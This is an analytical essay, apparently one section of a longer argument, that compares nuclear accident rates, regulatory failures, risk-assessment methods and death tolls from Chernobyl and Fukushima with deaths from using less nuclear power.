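Defenders of nuclear power often reply that Chernobyl has little to do with Western reactors, because no Western regulator would have licensed its design. They are largely right about the physics. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quotes a 1975 American textbook that calls the reaction's tendency to speed up as water boils "obviously not a desirable state of affairs".

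The containment was weaker too. An RBMK had separate enclosures around parts of the cooling system. The one around the core could withstand two fuel channels bursting at once. If more burst, the steam could lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear the remaining channels apart, as happened in 1986. Even so, Shteynberg's commission thought nobody had done enough research to say how much a full containment would have helped.

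Neither feature would have ruled out a licence by itself. Canada's standard reactors also have a positive void coefficient, but they have two independent fast shutdown systems and a containment. Britain ran early gas-cooled reactors with no full containment. The RBMK was unusual in combining a positive coefficient with a slow shutdown system that could briefly increase reactivity.

The objection that a Western regulator would have refused the RBMK, Chernobyl's reactor design, works well against anyone who uses Chernobyl to predict how a Western reactor will fail. It works less well against the argument about assurances, because people had discounted a known warning at both Three Mile Island, a licensed American plant, and Fukushima Daiichi, whose oldest reactor was an American design with a containment. The objection also credits the regulator, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks reactors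 would be just as safe without one.

### Secrecy, doubt and not looking

People use the word "cover-up" for several kinds of failure that need different remedies. Each of the accidents involved some secrecy, some discounting of a known hazard, and some failure to look for one:

| | Kept information back | Knew of a hazard but discounted it | Didn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Babcock & Wilcox didn't tell customers about stuck valves | The company let its engineer's warning drop | Few people studied small leaks |
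| Chernobyl | Officials gave a false cause for the Leningrad accident | Designers left the rods unchanged after 1983 | Nobody calculated the void coefficient below half power |
| Fukushima | TEPCO held back the 2008 figure until March 2011 | Managers sent the figure away for study | Regulators didn't require plans for a long blackout |

A legal duty to disclose, with penalties, can reduce secrecy. When operators or officials discount a hazard, someone who doesn't have to pay for the repair needs the power to order it. At TEPCO and the Soviet ministry, the people who judged the warnings would also have borne the cost of acting on them. Failure to look for hazards is the hardest problem to fix from outside. An inspector can at best ask what nobody has calculated, and American inspectors before 1979 were as preoccupied with big pipe breaks as the companies were.

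All three countries had nuclear regulators, so none of these accidents shows what happens without regulation. Too few rules is also too simple an explanation for any of them. In the United States, the NRC had regulated some things in great detail and neglected others. The President's Commission thought American rules had become so many and so complex that they could be a "negative factor" in safety, because companies put immense effort into compliance and mistook it for safety. Accelerationists could cite that view, but the Commission also found that the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had received its licence with several safety issues unresolved, and that these were still unresolved 13 months later.

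The Soviet Union had reasonable rules on paper. Regulations from 1974 required designers to list every way a reactor broke the safety standards and to get each exception approved. Shteynberg's commission found major violations in Unit 4's design, but the designers had listed none and the authorities had approved it. Until 1984, one of the bodies that approved it was a division of the ministry responsible for the design. The regulator had never been separate enough for "capture" to describe this well.

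Fukushima best fits the description of regulatory capture. The regulator was formally a separate agency and could demand better protection, but it relied on the companies for expertise and shared their interest in avoiding lawsuits and shutdowns. More rules would have helped little if the same officials had asked TEPCO how to write them.

These failures give some support to Techdirt's view that the nuclear industry brought harsh rules on itself. *Safe Enough?*, a history of American reactor regulation, makes a similar argument, according to a *Book Review*, but blames regulators as well as the industry for misunderstanding the early risks. The reviewer likes the argument but isn't sure how much of it to believe.

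Poor information contributed to all three accidents, even though Babcock & Wilcox had the valve reports, the Soviet designers had the rod measurements and TEPCO had the wave height. In each case the information went no further when acting on it would have been expensive, caused delays or damaged reputations, or when nobody had the job of passing it on. Before Three Mile Island, a 1977 American rule already required suppliers to report serious safety defects to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, in October 1979, seven months after the core melted, investigators began looking into whether the company had broken that rule.

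## How often reactors melt down: calculated and observed rates

Engineers can estimate how often reactors melt down by calculating the chance that each safeguard fails, or by counting the meltdowns that have happened. Calculation works even for a reactor that hasn't been built, but it leaves out any failure the engineers didn't think of. A count includes meltdowns with causes nobody foresaw, but so few meltdowns have happened that the estimated rate is imprecise.

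### A small fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates accident frequency from the chances that individual components and operators fail. Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the grid. They draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system, they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the smaller failures that could cause it.

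Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years. It can then cool its core with electric pumps, which run on either of two diesel generators, or with a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. The calculation goes like this:

- A generator fails if its engine doesn't start (a 1.5% chance) or its fuel valve sticks (0.5%), so each generator has about a 2% chance of failing.
- The electric pumps stop only if both generators fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
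- Cooling stops only if the steam-driven pump, which has a 5% chance of failing, fails too: 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.00002.
- The plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, so the core melts 0.05 × 0.00002 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million reactor-years.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the generators and the steam pump's controls share a basement, and once in 10,000 years a flood fills it and cuts the power lines. Such a flood would melt the core a hundred times as often as all the other failures in the tree combined, so making each generator ten times as reliable would hardly change the total meltdown rate.

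A flood like this is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once. Many are more ordinary, such as a mechanic setting the valves wrongly on both generators on the same day. Analysts can estimate how often these happen from maintenance records. If 5% of generator failures also take out the other generator, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014. Rare floods are harder to include in the calculation because there may be no record of one.

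The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators in one afternoon. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), the physicist Suvrat Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

### A meltdown as unlikely as a meteor

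The American government had wanted a reliable estimate of the probability of a reactor accident since the 1950s. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year. But the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

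In 1972 the commission began a proper calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), written by an agency historian, says the commission's officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one meltdown in 200 years, and the team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It put the yearly chance that an accident at those reactors would kill 1,000 people or more at one in a million, the same as its estimate for a meteor.

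The meteor comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. Elsewhere in their summary, the team estimated that a very severe accident could also cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. They thought it significant that similar reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Raju objects that this was far too little experience to support their estimate of the meltdown rate. He is right, since even if cores melted once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no meltdown in 200 would be 82%.

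After the congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound in praiseworthy ways and that fault trees, with enough data, were the best tool available. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The reasons included thin data and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Lewis was especially critical of the summary, which he said was written as a public statement that reactors were safe.

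On 18 January 1979, ten weeks before a core melted at Three Mile Island, the NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable, though it still supported wider use of PRA.

The Three Mile Island accident restored the credibility of probabilistic risk assessment. As the NRC's historian points out, Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as important routes to a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. This counts against Devanney's claim that almost all nuclear accidents followed sequences missing from the event trees. The Browns Ferry cable fire of 1975 supports his claim better. He sensibly argues that engineers should have chosen a sealant that didn't burn instead of concentrating on event trees, although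 a good fire analysis might have led them to choose one.

### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

The IAEA's total, which Raju uses, was 15,247 reactor-years at the end of 2012. Between 411 and 440 reactors have been working since then, depending on who is counting, so thirteen more years bring the total to between 20,600 and 21,000 at the end of 2025. The round figure of 20,000 is slightly low, but the difference hardly matters when there have been so few accidents.

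Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make three accidents, or one in about 6,700 reactor-years. That is three times the rate Rasmussen's team calculated, but it could partly be bad luck. If accidents are independent and happen at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is μ:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

At one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns so far is 1. The Poisson formula gives a 36.8% chance of none, 36.8% of one and 18.4% of two, which leaves 8% for three or more. The record therefore counts against the 1975 estimate but doesn't refute it.

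The same formula shows which rates are compatible with three accidents. The chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5% if the expected number were 8.77, and the chance of seeing three or more would be only 2.5% if it were 0.62. Dividing 20,000 reactor-years by these numbers gives a 95% interval from one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. The interval includes both the 1975 estimate and the NRC's goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

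### What to count

The answer changes a good deal with the definition of a meltdown and the choice of reactors:

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval | Chance of this many or more at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three famous accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Every reactor that melted in them | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 0.4% |
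| Raju's list, with partial meltdowns | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 | 0.001% |
| Accidents outside countries with Soviet designs | 2 | 17,200 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 2,400 | 21% |
| American accidents | 1 | 5,100 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 | 23% |

Raju counts the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately because each contributed its own reactor-years to the total. That is a fair way to calculate the average number of melted reactors per reactor-year. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they weren't independent, and the intervals and percentages in the second and third rows look more precise than they should.

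He also includes partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. The 1969 accident melted 50 kilograms of fuel, a tiny part of the core. Both French reactors were gas-cooled, so their accidents can't be used to test an estimate that Rasmussen's team made for American water-cooled reactors.

The physicist Thomas Rose and the statistician Trevor Sweeting reach a different total in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018). They count Fukushima as one accident and add a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland, but leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. Their list and Raju's share only the three famous accidents. The lists differ partly because the IAEA publishes no historical list, and governments' reports to it stay public for only twelve months.

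Rose and Sweeting counted four core-melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or one in about 3,700. From this they predicted about three more over the next 25 years, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.7. None has happened in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011. At their rate, the chance of having no accidents in that time was about 20%, so the record since 2011 doesn't refute their estimate.

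The last two rows of the table use Rose and Sweeting's figures for each country. About 14% of the reactor-years came from countries that ran mainly Soviet designs. Leaving those countries out lowers the observed rate only slightly, because it removes many years without an accident along with Chernobyl. The American row includes only one accident, and its interval is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it about whether American reactors are safer than others.

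George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, calls this kind of counting "global statistical analysis" in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014) and contrasts it with PRA, which uses statistics on components such as pumps and valves. The problem with global counting is that it treats a 1967 gas-cooled reactor and a new water-cooled one as equally likely to melt down. But it includes shared causes of failure that nobody had thought to put in a fault tree.

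Rose and Sweeting say that earlier probabilistic risk assessments put the chance of a core melt between one in several tens of thousands and one in several hundred thousand reactor-years. But the American and German results they cite range from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900. The highest of these estimates exceeds the rate they observed, so official calculations have not always been too optimistic.

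### Once in two million years

Some manufacturers claim much lower rates. According to Raju, Westinghouse estimated that an AP1000 would suffer core damage once in about 2 million reactor-years, and the French company Areva estimated once in 1.4 million for its EPR. Officials of India's state nuclear company estimated once in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju tested these claims with Bayes' theorem, which shows how much evidence should change a probability. He started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then updated the probabilities using the accidents that had happened. Even with Fukushima counted as a single accident, he calculated a probability of less than one in a billion billion that the true rate was as low as Westinghouse's figure.

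The obvious objection is that the accidents happened to older reactors. Raju tried to meet it by letting safety improve steadily as the industry gained experience, and the probability was still only about one in a trillion. However, he had assumed that safety could have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors. Westinghouse was claiming a rate nearly 800 times lower than the one he observed, so his assumption had largely excluded the claim before he looked at the data. (He also dates Three Mile Island and Chernobyl two years too early in this calculation, which makes little difference.)

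That objection doesn't make Westinghouse's number believable. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 2 million would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 14,000 years of running the world's present fleet. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC urged caution about any calculated core-damage rate below one in 100,000, because of what the analysis might have missed. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that such analyses assumed far fewer worker mistakes than plants had experienced.

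PRA specialists reply that critics misunderstand what many of the figures cover. An analysis may cover only failures that start inside a plant during normal operation, so comparing its results with a record that includes tsunamis is unfair. This defence is valid for some studies, but Rasmussen's team said it had analysed floods and earthquakes, and Westinghouse's figures included external hazards.

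Raju also argues from liability. India capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. If the Kudankulam figure were right, insuring a reactor for that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, or some $40 at the exchange rate he uses. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability, which Raju takes as evidence that they don't believe their own numbers. It is some evidence, but a supplier might also refuse because a future government could ignore the cap, as Raju acknowledges, or because one enormous claim could bankrupt it.

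### Most of the cost comes from one accident

An accident rate doesn't measure how bad the accidents are. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents, broadly defined as any event at a nuclear facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. It estimates the cost of each, including $6 million for every death. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

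For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, they found that the chance of the cost exceeding x million dollars is roughly (20 ÷ x)^0.55. This is a Pareto distribution, a "heavy-tailed" distribution in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. About 28% of these accidents should cost over $200 million, and 8% over $2 billion. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an accident only about 3.5 times rarer. The most expensive accidents therefore account for most of the average cost, which would be infinite if there were no maximum.

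They estimated an average loss of $1.5 billion a year worldwide if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times as high. They compare the smaller sum to losing an entire plant every year. But spread over the world's nuclear output, the two sums come to about 55 cents and about $2 per megawatt-hour, while wholesale electricity sells for tens of dollars. The average loss is therefore affordable, though no company could easily pay for an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

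The researchers also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon-kings", events too extreme to fit even a heavy-tailed pattern. They think some accidents pass a threshold and run out of control. The evidence for this is thin. They based the result for radiation releases on 15 events, including four supposed dragon-kings, one of which was Three Mile Island, which did little harm to the public. For costs, the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A related paper, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings but concedes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

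The cost data have problems too. Wheatley and colleagues searched for published reports in English, so they probably missed accidents elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting found signs of this in an earlier list by Sovacool, which had about 13 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in the United States and fewer than 4 in other countries. They couldn't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or Americans reported more of them. The cost of a large accident also depends on government decisions about evacuation and clean-up, so it is an imperfect measure of the accident's physical severity.

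In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident as expensive as Fukushima within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous" uncertainty. The abstract of their short 2016 paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which used 216 events, gives a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. The difference shows how much these forecasts depend on a few events and the model fitted to them.

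### Have meltdowns become rarer?

Rasmussen's team expected accidents per reactor to decline with experience, as they had for cars and aircraft. There is some evidence of this for less serious accidents. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl, and then settled at roughly one per 300 to 500 reactor-years. The median cost of an accident also fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million to $77 million, but the most extreme accidents became more expensive.

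Rose and Sweeting used two lists of accidents to check whether the accident rate had fallen, and the results differed. On Sovacool's list, the rate fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 per 250 in 2010, a modest gain given that operating experience had grown 150-fold. A shorter list from the Guardian newspaper showed no clear improvement. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), they say their results support the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that major accidents are unavoidable in such complex systems. But a rate of one in several thousand reactor-years shows only that accidents have happened, and better-designed plants might still have prevented them.

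Meltdowns seem to have become much rarer, but the evidence is weak. Two of the three famous accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the roughly 17,000 since, about an eightfold drop in the rate. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least two of the three came that early. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because dividing the record just after Chernobyl makes the improvement look as large as possible.

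The years since Fukushima are too few to show whether reactors have become safer. At a rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the chance of no accident in the 6,000 reactor-years since then was about 41%. If new equipment and procedures had halved the rate, the chance would have been 64%. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if reactors became twice as safe as if they didn't improve.

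Engineers could answer some questions sooner by studying smaller failures. Between 1990 and 1992, American plants sent the NRC more than 6,600 reports of things not working as designed, according to figures Rose and Sweeting quote. AI developers have no comparable record. Engineers can use the plants' reports to check the failure rates they enter for valves and generators, but not to estimate how often a flood will reach the basement. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, thought the NRC was making reasonable use of PRA, but warned that uncertainty about external events such as floods would continue to affect the results.

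## Deaths from nuclear accidents and deaths from using less nuclear power

Published death tolls for Chernobyl range from about 50 to nearly a million. Estimates of how many people have died because the world used less nuclear power are just as uncertain, since they depend on which power stations would have run if it had used more. The accelerationists' first premise, that society lost a great deal when nuclear power stalled, holds only if using less nuclear power killed far more people than Chernobyl did.

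### The dead and the predicted dead of Chernobyl

About thirty plant workers and firefighters died within weeks of the explosion, most from radiation sickness. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses research on radiation, counts 30, according to World Nuclear Association's *Health Impacts*. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026), by an American doctor who treated the victims in Moscow, gives 29 deaths among people who received high radiation doses and three from the explosion itself.

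The fallout also contained radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures and got into milk. The thyroid gland absorbs iodine, so children who drank the milk received high doses to the thyroid. By 2006 doctors had diagnosed about 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or teenagers at the time, and 15 of the patients had died. The survival rate in Belarus was almost 99%, according to EHS Today's *New Report Pegs Eventual Chernobyl Toll at 4,000 Deaths*. UNSCEAR considered 43 deaths conclusively due to radiation, the 15 from thyroid cancer and 28 from radiation sickness.

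The larger death tolls are predictions. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) announced the conclusion of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the accident. The estimate covers only the 600,000 or so most exposed people: clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. In its report, published by the IAEA, the Forum expected perhaps 100,000 people in these groups to die of cancers with other causes, and called its projections highly uncertain. Scientific American traced the supposedly new estimate of 4,000 deaths to a 1996 study.

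A year later the World Health Organization (WHO) included several million more people in contaminated areas and estimated up to 9,000 deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, then predicted about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a 95% range from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace and others have estimated 90,000 or more, according to The World (2013).

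The highest well-known estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, 985,000 by 2004, comes from a 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and blamed the difference on radiation. But death rates in the former Soviet Union rose steeply in the 1990s for other reasons, including alcohol and economic collapse, so this method can't isolate the effect of radiation.

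### Dose times risk

Apart from Yablokov's, these predictions mostly come from multiplying a collective dose (everyone's doses added together) by the risk of fatal cancer per sievert. For the inhabitants of the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe, Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* uses lifetime doses of 156,000 and 163,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5% per sievert:

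(156,000 + 163,000) × 0.05 = about 16,000 deaths

That happens to match the IARC prediction, although Cardis and colleagues used more detailed models. The table shows the same calculation for other populations and for twice the risk. The dose for the most exposed group is a rough total from the Forum's averages, and the world dose is an older estimate from IEEE Spectrum.

| People included | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths at 5% per sievert | Deaths at 10% per sievert |
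|---|---|---|---|
| The 600,000 most exposed | 35,000 | 1,750 | 3,500 |
| Inhabitants of the Soviet Union | 156,000 | 7,800 | 15,600 |
| Those and the rest of Europe | 319,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| The world | 600,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the toll by 17, while changing the risk only doubles it. So the dispute is mostly about whom to include. (The second and third rows leave out the clean-up workers, whose doses would add a few thousand deaths.)

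The disagreement about risk is over whether a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose received at once. The 5% figure assumes that it does. The Forum apparently didn't assume this, because its prediction of 2,200 deaths among 200,000 clean-up workers with an average dose of about 0.1 sievert works out at 11% per sievert. The best-known low toll therefore applies a high risk to a small population. TORCH, a report by the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie, applies 10% to 400,000 person-sieverts and gets 40,000 deaths, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Using 10% is defensible because the INWORKS study of nuclear workers found no sign that slow exposure was safer.

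All the rows below the first depend heavily on the linear no-threshold model. Outside the Soviet Union, the lifetime dose averages about a third of a millisievert across roughly 500 million people, far less than most people get from natural sources in a year. If such small additional doses do no harm, the estimate in the third row falls by half.

Health records can't settle the matter. IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* finds no clear rise in European cancer rates due to the accident, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports 450 thyroid cancers between 1990 and 2016 among 360,700 people from contaminated parts of Ukraine, compared with an expected 347.5, but no overall excess of solid cancers. Their average external dose was 22.4 millisieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert, about 400 of them would eventually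 die because of that dose, too few to stand out among the nearly 27,000 cancers already recorded in the group.

About 16,000 deaths is a reasonable central estimate for anyone who accepts the linear model. Someone who rejects it should still count more than 43, because there is good evidence of harm at the doses many clean-up workers received.

### Fukushima and the evacuation

Radiation from Fukushima has killed few people, if any. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, but this was a compensation decision, which requires less than scientific proof. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi on their study of Japanese electricity prices, cites a projection of 130 eventual radiation deaths and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Fukushima Prefecture's count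 of deaths related to the disaster has since passed 2,300.

Most of these people were old. Some died of exhaustion or after losing medical care, others died in shelters and temporary housing, and some killed themselves. Local panels decide which deaths qualify the family for a payment, and the deaths they accept include some people whom the earthquake and tsunami would have displaced anyway. More than forty patients from one hospital and its nursing home died after a badly organised evacuation that left some of them on buses for hours.

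Deaths from evacuation should be left out of an estimate of how dangerous radiation is, but included in a count of the deaths nuclear power causes, because when a reactor melts down, officials will nearly always evacuate people nearby before they know how much radioactive material will escape. Evacuating was sensible in the first days at Fukushima.

People who think the public overreacts to radiation often blame the deaths from the Fukushima evacuation on fear. That explanation fits the later months and years better than the early days, because by then officials had measured the doses and still kept people away from places where the added risk was small. Better planning could have saved many of the hospital patients without leaving anyone near the reactors. The deaths belong in the accident's toll, but a country that plans its evacuations well could have far fewer in a similar accident.

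### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Dividing deaths from accidents and pollution by electricity produced allows a comparison between energy sources. The most quoted figures for fossil fuels come from a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, use them, and so does the research website Our World in Data, which adds wind and solar power:

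| Source | Kharecha and Hansen | Their 95% range | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 | 7.2–114 | 24.6 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11.2 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not given | 0.03 |
| Wind | not given | not given | 0.04 |
| Solar | not given | not given | 0.02 |

The small differences between the death rates for nuclear, wind and solar power mean very little. The wind and solar figures come from a short list of accidents, many from years when solar panels produced hardly any electricity, and a few more deaths would change their ranking.

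Nuclear power's death rate depends on the Chernobyl toll. Reactors have produced roughly 108,000 terawatt-hours since 1971, based on Kharecha and Hansen's total and recent output. With 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, the rate is 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour. With 16,000 from Chernobyl it is 0.17, and with 60,000 it is 0.58, about a fifth of the rate for gas. Only Yablokov's toll would put nuclear power above gas, at about 9 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is well below the rate for coal.

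Researchers also calculate deaths from coal, mostly by multiplying a small increase in risk by a large population. Kharecha and Hansen accept the modelled deaths from air pollution, but suggest that their modelled 4,900 deaths from nuclear power could be about a hundred times too high, because UNSCEAR could attribute only 43. Nobody could identify most of coal's victims either. Treating the two calculations differently is partly justified, because researchers have observed higher death rates at ordinary levels of air pollution, while the evidence on tiny radiation doses is much weaker. Even so, a fair comparison should use modelled figures for both, and by those figures nuclear power is still hundreds of times safer than coal.

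The bigger weakness is that coal's death rate varies between plants and over time. The *Lancet* figures describe European plants of about twenty years ago, and Kharecha and Hansen give 77 deaths per terawatt-hour for some Chinese plants. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, and 1,600 in 2020. By that estimate, the death rate fell from about 22 per terawatt-hour to about 2, mainly because plants installed filters and scrubbers or closed.

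### What the averages leave out

Death rates leave out the other harms of a reactor accident. Chernobyl contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986, and they and their successor governments later moved about 220,000 more. In Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, the government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

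The Chernobyl emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion in 2019 dollars, according to Chernobyl Forum figures cited in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Belarus, which received most of the fallout, spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991 and was still spending 6% in 2002. Averaging such losses over 108,000 terawatt-hours of other countries' electricity does not reduce them for the country that bears them.

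The averages also understate the harm from fossil fuels, because Kharecha and Hansen leave out climate change and all non-fatal illness. They cite estimates that fossil fuels cause about ten serious illnesses for every death, compared with three for nuclear power. They calculate that nuclear power prevented about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse-gas emissions between 1971 and 2009.

### Closing reactors that worked

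The best evidence of harm from using less nuclear power comes from Germany and Japan, which shut down working reactors after Fukushima. The owners had already paid to build these plants, so estimates of the harm don't depend on guesses about whether anyone would have ordered them or what they would have cost to build.

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and closed the rest in stages. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records, to predict how much each German power station produces at given levels of demand, fuel prices and renewable output. The paper compares the model's predictions with and without the closed reactors. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing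 for faster investment in renewables (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*).

The 2019 version of the study estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. It estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. The version Jarvis and colleagues (2022) published in a journal gave a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. People who quote the 1,100 deaths are usually quoting the 2019 version.

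Even on the lower range, the closures look like a bad mistake. If the policy removed ten reactors, each with a one-in-6,700 chance of a severe accident per year (the observed world rate), Germany would have avoided one accident every 670 years on average. Even at €3 billion a year, the closures would cost about €2 trillion over that time, so they would pay off only if an accident cost at least that much. The Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima are much lower. This calculation leaves out savings on nuclear waste, but Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimated savings from avoided accidents and waste fell far short of the costs.

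In Japan, Neidell and colleagues studied electricity prices instead of air pollution. Power companies replaced the idle reactors with imported fossil fuels, and prices rose most in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

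The first version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), concluded that ending nuclear production had probably killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 journal article drops that comparison. The estimate of 1,280 deaths covers only big cities. It is higher than the early count of 1,232 evacuation deaths but lower than the present count of over 2,300, so the claim now depends on extending the result to the whole country. The government's appeals to save electricity may also have been strongest in the regions where prices rose most, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

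Even with the reactors closed, Japan might have prevented many of these deaths by subsidising heating for old people. But the estimate leaves out air pollution from the replacement fuels, so the full toll of the shutdown could be higher.

### Reactors nobody built

The claim that nuclear power has saved nearly two million lives comes from a study by Kharecha and Hansen. They assumed that without reactors, the world would have produced the same electricity between 1971 and 2009 from fossil fuels, about 95% of it from coal. They multiplied the electricity from each fuel by that fuel's death rate and got 1.84 million deaths prevented. Because the rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of four in each direction, the true number could be below half a million or above seven million.

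The assumption about coal matters most, because the number would be about a tenth as large if gas had replaced all the reactors. Kharecha and Hansen defend their choice by pointing out that efficient gas plants suited to running all the time became available only in the early 1990s, after most reactors had opened. That is convincing for the 1970s and 1980s. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues accused them of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen denied this in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013).

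The 1.84 million is an estimate of how many deaths existing reactors prevented. It doesn't measure how many people died because governments and utilities built too few reactors, though people often use it that way.

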